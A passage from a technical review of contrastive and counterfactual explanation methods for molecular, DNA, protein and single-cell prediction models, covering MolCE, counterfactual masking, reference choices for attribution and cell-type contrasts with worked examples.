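The main example is a compound that the model correctly labelled "non-selective", with D2-selective as the foil. Replacing its fluorine atom with chlorine gave a shift of zero, while large substituents containing an ether group (an oxygen atom between two carbons) moved the prediction towards D2. The three best scaffold swaps gave shifts of 0.32 to 0.34. Each replaced a five-membered ring with a pyrroline, a different five-membered ring with one nitrogen atom.

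Two of the three swaps also changed the chain between the rings to an amide. Their shifts reflect the combined effect of both changes, so they don't show how much each one contributed. It would help to swap only the ring, then only the chain, and compare the results.

As a check, Lamens and Bajorath counted how often the pyrroline ring occurs in the data. It is in 31 per cent of the D2-selective compounds, but only 9 per cent of the D4-selective and 10 per cent of the non-selective ones, so the model could have learned to associate it with D2 selectivity. But there are only 29 D2-selective compounds, and nine of them contain the ring. Most of the 29 belong to six series of close analogues, so the nine could come from one or two research projects.

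For D4, they instead examined D4-selective compounds that the model had wrongly labelled "non-selective". The wrong label was the fact and the correct one was the foil. Substituent swaps again made little difference. The scaffolds that moved the prediction furthest towards the correct label all contained a piperazine, a six-membered ring with two nitrogen atoms, linked to another nitrogen-containing ring. Piperazine occurs in 65 per cent of the D4-selective compounds, 31 per cent of the D2-selective ones and 43 per cent of the non-selective ones. The mislabelled compounds lacked this combination of rings, which plausibly explains the mistakes.

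They averaged the shifts over all correctly predicted non-selective compounds, with D3-selective as the foil. Scaffolds with amide chains and naphthalene (two fused rings of carbon atoms) favoured D3 selectivity. Scaffolds that combined nitrogen-containing rings with thiophene or thiazole (both sulphur-containing rings) favoured the original prediction. These averages cover many test compounds, but they depend on models that learned the D3-selective class from 18 compounds.

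### No compound against both foils

The study doesn't establish that changing the foil from D2 to D4 moves credit from pyrroline to piperazine. Each selective class served as a foil somewhere, but no example gives the same compound's results against both. The pyrroline result comes from a compound that the model predicted correctly, and the piperazine result comes from other compounds that it got wrong, so the credited rings may differ because the compounds do.

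The frequencies do suggest what a comparison of the two foils would find:

| Ring | D2-selective | D4-selective | Non-selective | Ratio, D2-selective to non-selective | Ratio, D4-selective to non-selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrroline | 31% | 9% | 10% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Piperazine | 31% | 65% | 43% | 0.7 | 1.5 |

A ratio above 1 means the ring is more common in the foil's class than among non-selective compounds. If the model followed these frequencies, adding a pyrroline to a non-selective compound would favour D2 and have almost no effect on D4. Adding a piperazine would favour D4 but count against D2, so the sign of its shift would depend on the foil.

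This would be easy to check. The model already returns probabilities for all three classes for each compound, so one can calculate both shifts for every swap without rerunning it. Lamens and Bajorath have also released their data and code.

### Controls and a comparison with SHAP

Some of the controls checked whether the new compounds were too unusual for the model to handle. The model was about as confident on them as on the real test compounds, and they were about as similar to the training compounds as the test compounds were. Lamens and Bajorath measured this similarity by *Tanimoto similarity*, the number of fingerprint features that two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 42 and they share 35, the similarity is 35 / 47, or 0.74.

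A shift might be large simply because the swap changed much of the molecule. To test this, they correlated the shifts with the similarity between the original and new compounds. They found correlations of only −0.08 to −0.24 and concluded that specific changes caused the shifts. That conclusion may be too strong, because if large changes produce large shifts in both directions, the positive and negative shifts will partly cancel in such a correlation. Correlating similarity with the absolute size of the shift would be a better test.

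They also shuffled the selectivity labels and retrained the models, and the original shifts disappeared. The shifts therefore depend on a real pattern in the labels, but the model may not have relied on the ring that a chemist notices in the top-ranked scaffolds.

Lamens and Bajorath compared MolCE's piperazine result with credits from SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP. SHAP also gave the piperazine strong credit for D4 selectivity, but it highlighted large areas of each molecule, and they found MolCE's result clearer.

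The agreement is encouraging because SHAP credits features differently from MolCE. However, the researchers applied SHAP to D4-selective compounds that contained the ring and MolCE to misclassified compounds that lacked it, so the results address different questions about different molecules. MolCE's result may also look simpler because it averages over many compounds and shows only the highest-ranking scaffolds, from which a person picks out the common feature. A fairer comparison would use SHAP to explain the difference between the D4-selective and non-selective scores for the same compounds.

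### Searching for similar molecules with another prediction

MolCE builds on earlier work that looked for counterfactual molecules. In *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules*, Wellawatte, Seshadri and White (2022) used Tanimoto similarity to measure how close a counterfactual is to the original molecule. When the model predicts a number, such as solubility, the user chooses how much the prediction must change for a molecule to count as a counterfactual.

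Their method writes the molecule as a string of symbols in SELFIES, a notation in which every string describes a molecule whose atoms have an allowed number of bonds. It makes 3,000 variants by deleting, inserting or replacing up to two symbols, and runs the model on all of them. It then groups similar variants and reports from each group the molecule closest to the original that has a different prediction, so the user sees several ways to change the output. Like van der Waa and colleagues' local trees, the method needs only the model's outputs.

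Wellawatte and colleagues demonstrated it on three tasks. In one, a random forest predicted that a molecule would not pass from the blood into the brain, and removing or altering the molecule's carboxylic acid group reversed the prediction. In another, a neural network labelled a molecule active against HIV, and replacing an amide group at one end with an amine changed the prediction to "inactive".

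The third task, predicting solubility in water, has no classes, but the user can still ask why the predicted value isn't higher or why it isn't lower. Each question has a different foil, and the method finds separate molecules for each. For one molecule, the changes involved an ester group, the length of a carbon chain and groups that can form hydrogen bonds with water.

The number and type of permitted changes strongly affected which molecules the method suggested. With three changes to the string, most variants no longer resembled the original, and with five, almost none resembled it. When the method could use any symbol in the training data, its top suggestion for making one molecule more soluble contained a copper ion. When it could use charged atoms freely, it could change the prediction just by adding a charge. The fingerprints of these molecules were as similar to the original's as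 that of a more ordinary suggestion, but the molecules did little to help a chemist understand why the original wasn't more soluble.

Wellawatte and colleagues therefore recommend a short list of common elements, though they acknowledge that the choice is subjective. Another solution is to search a database of known compounds. They tried this for the cancer drug Gleevec, and the counterfactuals they found were real compounds but resembled Gleevec less closely than generated ones do.

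These demonstrations show that the method can find understandable changes, but they are mostly individual examples. Wellawatte and colleagues didn't test how often the highlighted group was the one the model relied on.

### A fixed foil: compounds that act on two targets

With more than two classes, a search for any changed prediction may find a compound in a class that the chemist isn't interested in. In *Explaining Multiclass Compound Activity Predictions Using Counterfactuals and Shapley Values*, Lamens and Bajorath (2023) fixed the foil in advance. They trained random forests to sort compounds into four classes: active on target A only, active on target B only, active on both, and random compounds assumed to be inactive. For each correctly predicted single-target compound, they used a version of the same molecule-generating method to search for relatives that the model would label "both".

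They did this for two pairs of proteins:

| Target pair | Compounds in each class | Single-target compounds explained | Counterfactuals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| serotonin receptor 5-HT1A and noradrenaline transporter | 98 | 139 | 3,690 |
| acetylcholinesterase and beta-secretase 1 | 50 | 39 | 2,346 |

That is an average of about 27 counterfactuals per compound for the first pair and 60 for the second.

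They used SHAP to find which parts of the original and new molecules favoured the "both" prediction. In one compound active on a single target, replacing a small methylamino group with a ring system containing piperazine raised the probability of "both" from 0.04 to 0.44. In another, removing a linking chain and a fluorine-containing ring raised the probability from 0.12 to 0.37. SHAP then gave strong credit to a piperidine ring (six atoms, one of them nitrogen) that remained in the molecule.

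Although 0.37 was the highest of the four probabilities, the model still assigned a probability of 0.63 to the compound not acting on both targets. Reporting only the predicted label therefore makes the change look more decisive than it was.

The added or newly credited groups were more common in real compounds that act on both targets than in those that act on only one. For the first pair of targets, piperidine rings occurred in 29 per cent of dual-target compounds and 7 per cent of single-target ones. For the second pair, a benzyl-piperidine group occurred in 48 per cent of dual-target compounds and 10 per cent of single-target ones. Other researchers trying to design drugs for the second pair had reported compounds with a similar group.

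SHAP can credit features that a compound lacks. For the first pair, present features mainly explained the correct predictions for one single-target class, while absent features mainly explained those for the other. Lamens and Bajorath (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research*, point out that a picture with coloured atoms can't show absent features, because there are no atoms to colour. A comparison with a molecule that has the missing group can show them.

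### Different replacements for different foils

*Generation of Molecular Counterfactuals for Explainable Machine Learning Based on Core-Substituent Recombination* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2024) proposes a simpler way to find counterfactuals for a whole set of compounds. The method groups the compounds into series that share a core, extracts the core, and recombines it with a library of substituents. The model then predicts the class of each new compound, and those with a different predicted class from the original are the counterfactuals. Unlike random changes to a string, these substituent swaps are changes a chemist would recognise.

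*Systematic generation and analysis of counterfactuals for compound activity predictions* (2024) extended the method to models with several classes. These models predict which of several kinases a compound inhibits. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and many cancer drugs block them.

One example comes close to the missing test of a single compound against two foils. The model correctly predicted that a compound inhibits the kinase VEGFR2. According to the 2026 review, replacing its chloroaniline group (a ring with a chlorine and a nitrogen attached) had these effects:

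| Replacement for the chloroaniline group | New prediction |
|---|---|
| pyrrolidine carbonitrile | EGFR |
| acrylamide | JAK2 |

The same group is replaced in both cases, but the replacement depends on the foil. The pertinent negative therefore changes from the absence of one group when the foil is EGFR to the absence of another when the foil is JAK2. The comparison doesn't show credit moving from one part of the original compound to another.

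These two examples were selected from many counterfactuals. Replacing some other part of the compound might have changed the prediction to one kinase but not the other, which would show that different parts of the original separate it from each foil. To find out, one could list every successful swap for each foil and compare the positions they alter.

### Filling gaps with realistic fragments

Other methods start from an attribution and replace only the atoms it marks as important. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and bonds as links, and pass information along the links.

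Researchers often mask an atom in such a network by setting its features to zero. This leaves the links in place, so the network can still detect the shape of the masked part. It also creates an input unlike any in the training data.

Counterfactual masking has three steps:

1. Use an attribution method to select the important atoms, and remove them.
2. Fill each gap with several fragments that fit the rest of the molecule.
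3. Compare the original prediction with the average prediction for the completed molecules.

Suppose the original molecule has a predicted solubility of −2 on a logarithmic scale, and three completed molecules have −3, −3.5 and −4. Their average is −3.5, so the original fragment gets a credit of 1.5 for making the molecule more soluble. The completed molecules serve as reference inputs, and the credit explains why the prediction differs from the predictions for typical molecules that share the rest of the structure. Any completed molecule with a different predicted class is also a counterfactual.

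Janisiów and colleagues used two programs to fill the gaps. CReM takes fragments from a database of known compounds and places each one only next to atoms it has already occurred beside. It replaces a whole ring even if only one atom in the ring is important. DiffLinker generates atoms in three-dimensional space and can complete part of a ring, but it sometimes produces molecules that are invalid or that chemists couldn't make.

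### Does masking hide the fragment?

To test whether masking really hides a fragment, Janisiów and colleagues collected pairs of molecules that had one part in common. For each common part, they chose the two molecules with the greatest difference in predicted solubility and masked everything else. If masking worked perfectly, the network would give the same prediction for both. The average differences were:

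| Points where the masked part joins the rest | No masking | Features set to zero | CReM | Pairs tested, zeroing | Pairs tested, CReM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 2.81 | 2.08 | 1.68 | 517 | 454 |
| more than one | 2.52 | 1.60 | 1.32 | 638 | 341 |
| either | 2.91 | 1.80 | 1.72 | 783 | 510 |

In every case, CReM left a smaller difference than zeroing, and in the last row DiffLinker left an even smaller one. The molecules completed by CReM also resembled ordinary ones more closely in the network's internal representations.

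But over half of the original difference remained even with CReM. The gap between the methods is also hard to interpret, because CReM produced valid molecules for only 53 to 88 per cent of the pairs. If it failed mainly on the difficult pairs, its average would look better than it should. Comparing the methods only on pairs that both could handle would settle this.

### Realistic counterfactuals and close ones

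They then compared ways of finding counterfactuals. One of their three datasets concerned hERG, a channel in heart cells that some drugs block, with dangerous effects on the heart. The network classified each compound as a blocker or not. For counterfactual masking, Janisiów and colleagues replaced the 20 per cent of atoms that GradCAM ranked highest:

| Method | New molecules that changed the prediction | Similarity to the original | Difficulty of synthesis |
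|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar training compound with the other prediction | 100% | 0.30 | 3.14 |
| Method of Wellawatte and colleagues | 39% | 0.65 | 3.69 |
| Counterfactual masking with CReM | 30% | 0.51 | 3.10 |
| Counterfactual masking with DiffLinker | 61% | 0.41 | 3.63 |

The first column describes the molecules before the researchers discarded those that left the prediction unchanged. The other two columns describe the counterfactuals they kept. The first row scores 100 per cent by construction.

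The method of Wellawatte and colleagues produced the molecules closest to the original, while CReM produced the ones that were easiest to make. The two methods showed the same trade-off on the other two datasets, which concern enzymes that break down drugs. A chemist looking for the smallest change that alters the model's output might prefer the first method, while one who plans to test the explanation in a laboratory might prefer CReM.

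For one hERG blocker, GradCAM highlighted a positively charged nitrogen group, a common feature of such blockers. When CReM replaced this group with uncharged ones, the prediction changed. The older method's suggestions for the same compound included a triple bond inside a ring, which would be hard to interpret.

### Testing attributions on molecules

Janisiów and colleagues also used their replacements to test the faithfulness of attribution methods. For each method, they masked the 10 per cent of atoms that, according to the method, raised the prediction most. If the method was right, the prediction should fall. They did the same with the atoms that, according to the method, lowered the prediction most, in which case it should rise. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the prediction moved in the expected direction, as a range over five datasets; guessing would give 50 per cent.

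| Attribution method | Features set to zero | CReM | DiffLinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 76–84% | 63–76% | 54–59% |
| Integrated gradients | 70–84% | 52–68% | 53–54% |
| GNNExplainer, which learns a mask for the graph | 55–62% | 52–60% | 51–52% |
| Size of the gradient | 52–63% | 49–53% | 49–52% |
| Random atoms | 50% | 49–50% | 50% |

With realistic replacements, most of the methods did little better than guessing. GradCAM was the clearest exception, but only when CReM filled the gaps. Results also varied a lot between networks, with standard deviations of 10 to 41 percentage points.

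The choice of replacement can change which attribution method looks better. For one of the enzymes, CYP3A4, integrated gradients beat GradCAM by 84 to 79 per cent when the test replaced features with zeros, but GradCAM won by 72 to 56 per cent when CReM generated the replacements. The zeroing test may favour integrated gradients because that method also often uses an all-zero reference.

The lower scores with CReM don't prove that the attributions are less faithful than they seemed, because removing a group that raises the prediction won't lower it if the replacement raises it just as much. Janisiów and colleagues tried to prevent this by discarding molecules whose new atoms had an even stronger effect in the same direction. But they identified those molecules with the attribution method under test, so each method influenced which cases it was tested on. Using a different method to identify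 them, or keeping every molecule, would make the comparison fairer.

The test also doesn't involve a choice of foil. Three of the datasets have two classes and the other two have numerical outputs, so the test shows whether atoms raise or lower one score. A model with more than two classes, such as the kinase model, would make it possible to swap one foil for another and compare the explanations.

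### Explaining the model or the chemistry

An explanation that is completely faithful to the model may still be wrong about chemistry. *MPGE* (2026), which presents another method for explaining molecular predictions, distinguishes evidence that an explanation is faithful to a model from validated chemical knowledge.

Lamens and Bajorath's frequency counts show a high proportion of D2-selective compounds with a pyrroline. The model could therefore have learned to use the ring, but the counts don't show that it did. They also don't show that the ring causes selectivity, since it may be common in a series of compounds that are selective for another reason.

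In their 2026 review, they credit MolCE with "immediate causal inferences". That is reasonable only as a claim about the model, whose output does change with a swap. They acknowledge that establishing what causes a compound's biological activity usually requires experiments. For the pyrroline, that would mean making two compounds that differ only in this ring and measuring their potency at both receptors.

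The review also describes a model whose apparent chemical knowledge was misleading. The model proposed compounds that might bind to a protein, based on the protein's sequence, and it reproduced known active compounds for proteins that researchers had left out of its final training. But scrambling part of the sequence made little difference as long as about 50 to 60 per cent remained intact, wherever the intact parts were. The model relied on similarity to training examples and on memorised compounds, not on the parts of the protein involved in binding. A selectivity model could likewise credit a ring mainly because it resembles a familiar series.

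Lamens and Bajorath note that explanations in this field often can't be checked against a known correct answer. Researchers could create one, as Jacovi and colleagues did with planted words, by assigning artificial labels to real compounds. They might label a compound "D2-selective" if it contains one chosen ring, "D4-selective" if it contains another and "non-selective" if it contains neither, leaving out compounds with both. Once a model had learned this rule, a faithful explanation of why it predicted "non-selective" rather than "D2-selective" would have to pick out the absence of the first ring. If the foil were "D4-selective", the explanation would have to pick out the absence of the second ring instead.

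## DNA, protein and cell models

DNA is a chain built from four bases (A, C, G and T), and a protein is a chain built from 20 standard amino acids. Swapping one base or amino acid for another always gives a possible sequence, so these inputs are easier to alter than small molecules. Choosing what to compare them with is harder, and biologists often make that choice through their training data or reference input, without naming a foil.

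Nearly every cell in the body has the same DNA, but different cell types use different genes. Which genes a cell uses depends largely on *transcription factors*, proteins that attach to short DNA patterns called *motifs* and turn nearby genes up or down. Researchers train models to predict from a stretch of DNA whether a given transcription factor attaches there, or how active a gene is in a given cell type.

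### Changing one base at a time

*In silico mutagenesis* means changing each base on a computer and recording the effect on the model's output. Each altered sequence is a comparison input. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, compared this method with several kinds of attribution. They defined a base's importance as the average drop in the logit when it is replaced with each of the other three bases.

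Suppose a sequence has a logit of 2, and replacing one G lowers it to 0.5 with A, 1.1 with C and 0.8 with T. The falls are 1.5, 0.9 and 1.2, and the G's importance is the average fall, 1.2. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* describes a version that uses the largest fall instead, here 1.5. The choice matters when replacements have opposite effects. If one replacement lowers the logit by 3 and the other two each raise it by 1.5, the average is zero, although the first replacement has a large effect.

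The method needs three model runs per base, or 435 for a sequence of 145 bases. Like deleting one word at a time, it also misses redundancy, because changing one of two neighbouring motifs may have no effect if either alone can activate the gene.

### Empty, average and shuffled DNA

Attribution against a reference sequence scores all the bases together and needs far fewer runs. Models usually represent each base by four numbers, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). Three references are common:

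- All zeros, which means no base at any position. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* treats this as a sequence of unknown bases.
- Average base frequencies. If 40 per cent of the bases are G or C, every position is (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3).
- Shuffled copies of the input, which contain the same bases in a different order. The usual procedure also preserves how often each pair of bases occurs side by side.

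An all-zero input can be equivalent to an average input. *Not Just a Black Box* adjusted its network's first layer so that an all-zero input produced the same response there as the average of the four bases.

To see what the reference changes, suppose a model adds 0.1 to its score for every G or C, and 3 if the sequence contains a certain ten-base motif. A sequence of 100 bases with 60 Gs and Cs and one copy of the motif scores 9. If none of the references contains the motif, the credits add up as follows:

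| Reference | Score of the reference | Credit for the motif | Net credit for the share of G and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Average frequencies of this sequence | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Shuffled copies | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The last two references have the same share of G and C as the input, so that share gets no credit. They give different explanations in a real network because an average sequence contains fractions of bases, which the model never saw in training, while a shuffled copy is ordinary DNA.

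Prakash and colleagues tested all three. They took DNA from five human cell types, shuffled it, and put the motifs they had detected back in their original places, so they knew where the motifs were. They then trained networks on these sequences and measured how well each method's credits matched the motif positions. DeepLIFT consistently did better with shuffled references than with either of the others, and adding more of them improved the results up to about 20. However, the test may favour shuffled references because the background of every test sequence was shuffled DNA.

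Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than simple gradient × input. Prakash and colleagues suspect the cause is the straight line from reference to input, which passes through fractional bases. Along that line, the logits sometimes moved further from the input's logit before reaching it.

Published studies use different references. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* used 20 shuffled copies of each input, so its credits explain why the prediction for a sequence differs from the predictions for scrambled versions of it. *Base-pair resolution conservation data improves cell type specific sequence-to-expression prediction* used 32 sequences that contain no gene start, so its credits explain why a sequence produces more gene activity than DNA where little activity is expected.

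### Another class as the reference

A reference can also come from a class that the researchers want to contrast with the input's class. Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) chose references this way in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* to study *splicing*, in which a cell cuts pieces out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. Cells always keep some exons but include others only in certain tissues.

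Their model predicted how often six mouse tissues include an exon, using 1,357 features, which they combined into 781 groups. They wanted to know what distinguishes exons that the hippocampus, a part of the brain, includes at a different rate from exons that every tissue includes. A group counted as significant if it ranked higher for the hippocampus exons than for a random set. With integrated gradients along a straight line, the reference made a large difference:

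| Reference | Significant feature groups |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 |
| An autoencoder's output for an all-zero code | 73 |
| Median of the exons that every tissue includes | 621 |

An all-zero reference makes little sense here because it describes an exon of length zero. But finding more features isn't necessarily better, since the 621 groups are 80 per cent of the total and 70 to 100 were enough for the best predictions. More convincingly, the groups ranked highest with the median reference contained more of the known splicing features than those DeepSHAP ranked highest.

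This experiment changes the reference but not the output being explained, so it only implies a foil. *DARDN* does something similar with sites where the protein CTCF binds DNA. It explains the logit for sites gained in cancer, and its reference is the average base frequencies at constitutive sites, the model's other class. Explaining the difference between the two logits would have included the foil in the output as well as the reference.

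The training data can also supply a foil, because researchers choose what goes into the second class of a two-class model. Prakash and colleagues trained models to recognise DNA that is accessible to proteins in one cell type, and took the negative examples from DNA accessible in other cell types. A motif common to all accessible DNA would therefore not help to separate the classes. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2* (Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard, 2026) includes a model that separates promoters, the regions where the reading of a gene starts, from random coding DNA. For this model, "Why a promoter?" means "Why a promoter rather than coding DNA?", even when the question doesn't mention coding DNA.

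### Known motifs and what the model used

Biologists often check an attribution by looking for a known motif among the highlighted bases. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, ran this check systematically across five explanation methods, three DNA models and five transcription factors. The average rank correlation between any two methods was at most 0.373, and their top 20 positions overlapped by less than half. For the factors SP1 and TBP, the highlighted region almost never coincided with the known binding site, which Zhou and colleagues counted as a failure of the explanations.

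Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, give a different interpretation. They trained their own models for the same five factors, applied integrated gradients, and measured how much of the motif the highest-scoring stretch of DNA covered. Some overlap occurs by chance, especially with long motifs, so they corrected for it:

corrected recovery = (recovery − chance) / (1 − chance)

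They also ran the models on random DNA:

| Factor | Recovery | Chance | Corrected recovery | Model output, real sites | Model output, random DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 | 0.797 | 0.303 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 | 0.950 | 0.718 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 | 0.745 | 0.983 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 | 0.917 | 0.946 |

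The models for TBP and SP1 gave random DNA higher scores than real binding sites, so they can't have depended much on the motif. Simple classifiers based on short patterns of bases also performed almost as well. An attribution that ignored the motif may therefore have been faithful to the model, while highlighting the motif would have looked plausible but misrepresented how the model made its predictions.

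The MAX model also hardly distinguished real sites from random DNA, but the attribution still found part of the motif. The output for random DNA is therefore not enough to show whether a model uses a motif. Retraining also changed GATA1's corrected recovery, which varied from 0.27 to 0.49 over five training runs while the model's accuracy stayed almost the same.

Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires testing the model, but deletion tests can mislead here too. When Han and Kim masked every base, the CTCF model still returned 0.596, which counts as a binding site. Its average output fell from 0.676 to 0.555 with 32 bases masked, then rose to 0.767 with 128 masked. The masks themselves evidently acted as a signal.

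Kurth and colleagues compared the highlighted patterns with a database of known motifs. They also replaced highly ranked bases with unknown, random or complementary ones to see whether the prediction changed, but warn that random replacements can accidentally create new patterns.

Another option is to insert a motif into randomised DNA, which Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, explain tests whether the motif is enough by itself. *inMOTIFin* (2025) demonstrates this by inserting a GATA motif, a TAL motif or both into 1,000 shuffled sequences of 200 bases and recording the average change in each of the model's three outputs. Subtracting the change in the TAL output from the change in the GATA output would show how far a motif favours one over the other. The two-class models above can't show how credit changes with the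 foil, because each prediction has only one possible foil.

### One amino acid rather than another

Many protein language models learn to fill in hidden amino acids. For a hidden position, such a model gives each of the 20 amino acids a probability, and biologists use these probabilities to estimate which mutations a protein can tolerate. The usual score for replacing amino acid *a* with *b* is:

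score = log p(*b*) − log p(*a*)

This score equals the logit of *b* minus the logit of *a*, so it contrasts two outputs. If the original amino acid is the model's first choice, it is the fact and the mutation is the foil. The score is then the usual logit difference with its sign reversed.

*ViroGym* (2026), a benchmark for viral proteins, describes three versions of this score. One hides the position, another leaves the original amino acid in place, and the third puts the new one there. All three use the same fact and foil but different inputs. The benchmark also includes *grammaticality*, which is log p(*b*) alone. Like any log-probability without a named foil, it compares *b* with all the amino acids together.

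The credit for such a contrast can go to positions elsewhere in the protein. Suppose position 50 holds aspartate, which is small and negatively charged. Glutamate has the same charge but is longer, and asparagine is about the same size but has no charge. Three other positions make these invented contributions to the logits:

| Other position | Aspartate | Glutamate | Asparagine | Aspartate minus glutamate | Aspartate minus asparagine |
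|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, positively charged | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 80, which leaves little room | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 51, on the protein's surface | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The mutation scores are −2 for glutamate and −3 for asparagine. Position 80 explains why the model prefers aspartate to glutamate, and position 12 explains why it prefers aspartate to asparagine. Position 51 gets no credit in either case. One could test this by replacing the amino acid at position 12 with an uncharged one, which should shrink the score gap between aspartate and asparagine but leave the gap between aspartate and glutamate unchanged.

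Subtracting one mutation score from the other cancels the original amino acid's logit and gives −2 − (−3) = 1, the logit of glutamate minus that of asparagine. *Contextualizing Biological Language Models across Modalities via Logit-Space Contrastive Alignment* (2026) proves this more generally for proteins with several mutations, as long as both variants are scored at every position where either has changed. The proof turns two comparisons with the original into a direct comparison between mutants, but it doesn't show how much each of the other positions contributes to the result.

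The original amino acid does matter when biologists rank mutations at different positions, because log p(*a*) differs between positions. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in their review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, describe a study that compared model scores with large-scale mutation experiments. The models did worse when they gave the original sequence an unusually high or low probability.

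*MutAtlas* (2026) makes it easier to compare such scores with protein structures. The program FoldX estimates a protein's energy from its structure. *MutAtlas* subtracts FoldX's estimate for the original protein from its estimate for the mutant and reverses the sign, so a mutation that raises the energy by 2 scores −2. Agreement between the two kinds of score would support the model's prediction, but it wouldn't show which other positions the model relied on.

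Checks of protein attributions mostly test whether they are plausible. Hunklinger and Ferruz report that gradient-based attributions for predictions of antibody binding and of unstructured protein regions agreed well with known chemical properties. In another study they cite, the amino acids that received the most attention in a model of immune receptors overlapped significantly with structural features such as hydrogen bonds. They caution that a model may represent such a feature without using it to produce its output. They also suggest attributing each step of protein generation, in which a model selects one amino acid. These explanations would be fully contrastive if they also named an alternative to the selected amino acid.

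### One cell type rather than another

Laboratories can estimate how active each gene is in a single cell by counting its RNA copies. A classifier can then predict the cell's type from these numbers. Suppose it labels a cell "killer T cell", a kind of white blood cell that destroys infected cells. The gene *PTPRC* is active in nearly all white blood cells, *CD3E* in T cells and *CD8A* mainly in killer T cells. With invented contributions, the credits are:

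| Gene | Killer T | Helper T | B cell | Liver cell | Killer minus helper | Killer minus B | Killer minus liver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PTPRC* | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| *CD3E* | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| *CD8A* | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Fewer genes get credit when the foil is more similar to the fact. *CD8A* ranks last when the foil is a liver cell, but it is the only gene that still gets credit when the foil is a helper T cell.

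Decima, a model from Genentech, allows this kind of contrast. *Decoding sequence determinants of gene expression in diverse cellular and disease states* describes how the model, trained on single-cell data, predicts a gene's activity in particular cell types from the surrounding DNA. According to Genentech's documentation, users can list the cell types to explain and a second set to contrast them with. The example in Genentech's *Detecting and Clustering Seqlets with Modisco* looks for motifs that distinguish neurons from other cells. The other cells are a foil in the strict sense, but a single comparison doesn't test how the motifs change with the foil. Motifs common to all neurons could rank highly here but would not if the foil were another type of neuron.

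By contrast, *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* explains predictions for ten families of cells without a foil. For each family, the researchers summed the predictions for all its cell types and attributed the total to the DNA. A motif that works in every family keeps its full credit. Subtracting another family's credits would remove this shared credit only if the predictions were averaged instead of summed. If a motif adds 1 to the prediction for every cell type, it adds 10 to the total for a family of ten types and 4 to the total for a family of four, and subtracting would leave a misleading credit of 6.

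An explanation that uses a close foil also depends on the distinctions the model has learned least well. Nagai and colleagues point out that training on many cell types at once can favour signals common to all of them over signals that distinguish closely related types. *Current genomic deep learning models display decreased performance* reports that models perform worse in DNA regions that are accessible only in certain cell types. When the foil is a related cell type, a motif that matters in the cell may therefore get no credit because the model never learned the difference.

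A counterfactual explanation can also show which changes in gene activity would alter the label. In the example, silencing *CD8A* lowers the killer T logit to 6 and raises the helper T logit to 6, so the two labels tie. A counterfactual would need another change, such as activating *CD4*, a gene typical of helper T cells. Because genes tend to change together, a cell with just these two changes may never occur. *Central Dogma Transformer II* (2026) predicts how gene activity changes after an experimenter disrupts a piece of DNA, on a scale where 1 means doubled activity. The output already compares activity before and after the disruption, but it doesn't contrast cell types.

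Other studies set the contrast by choosing a reference. *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* used a typical normal tissue sample as the reference to explain why a model classified tissue as a tumour. *scATD*, which predicts whether cancer cells resist a drug, compared several references. With an all-zero reference, each gene seemed to affect resistance in only one direction, however active it was. With average activity as the reference, high and low activity of the same gene could have opposite effects. On lung cancer data, the feature ranking from the average reference had a correlation close to 1 with rankings from 10 or 20 randomly chosen samples.

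In a weighted sum of gene activities, a gene's credit measured against a reference of zero can't change sign from one cell to another, because gene activity is never negative. It can change sign if the reference is an average. Silent genes also get no credit against an all-zero reference, so inactive *CD4* could never be part of the explanation for a "killer T cell" prediction. It could be if the reference were an average helper T cell, since helper T cells normally express *CD4*.

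Laboratory experiments can test whether a motif separates two cell types. ZFIN, a zebrafish research database, describes one such experiment based on a model called BOM. The researchers took the five motifs with the most credit for a liver cancer cell line and the five with the most credit for an immune cell line. They made an artificial sequence for each motif by putting two copies of it into the same template, then measured the activity of all ten sequences in both cell lines. A motif that raised activity equally in both would not explain the difference between them. Running the same sequences through the model and comparing its outputs for the two cell types would also test whether the credits were faithful to the model.
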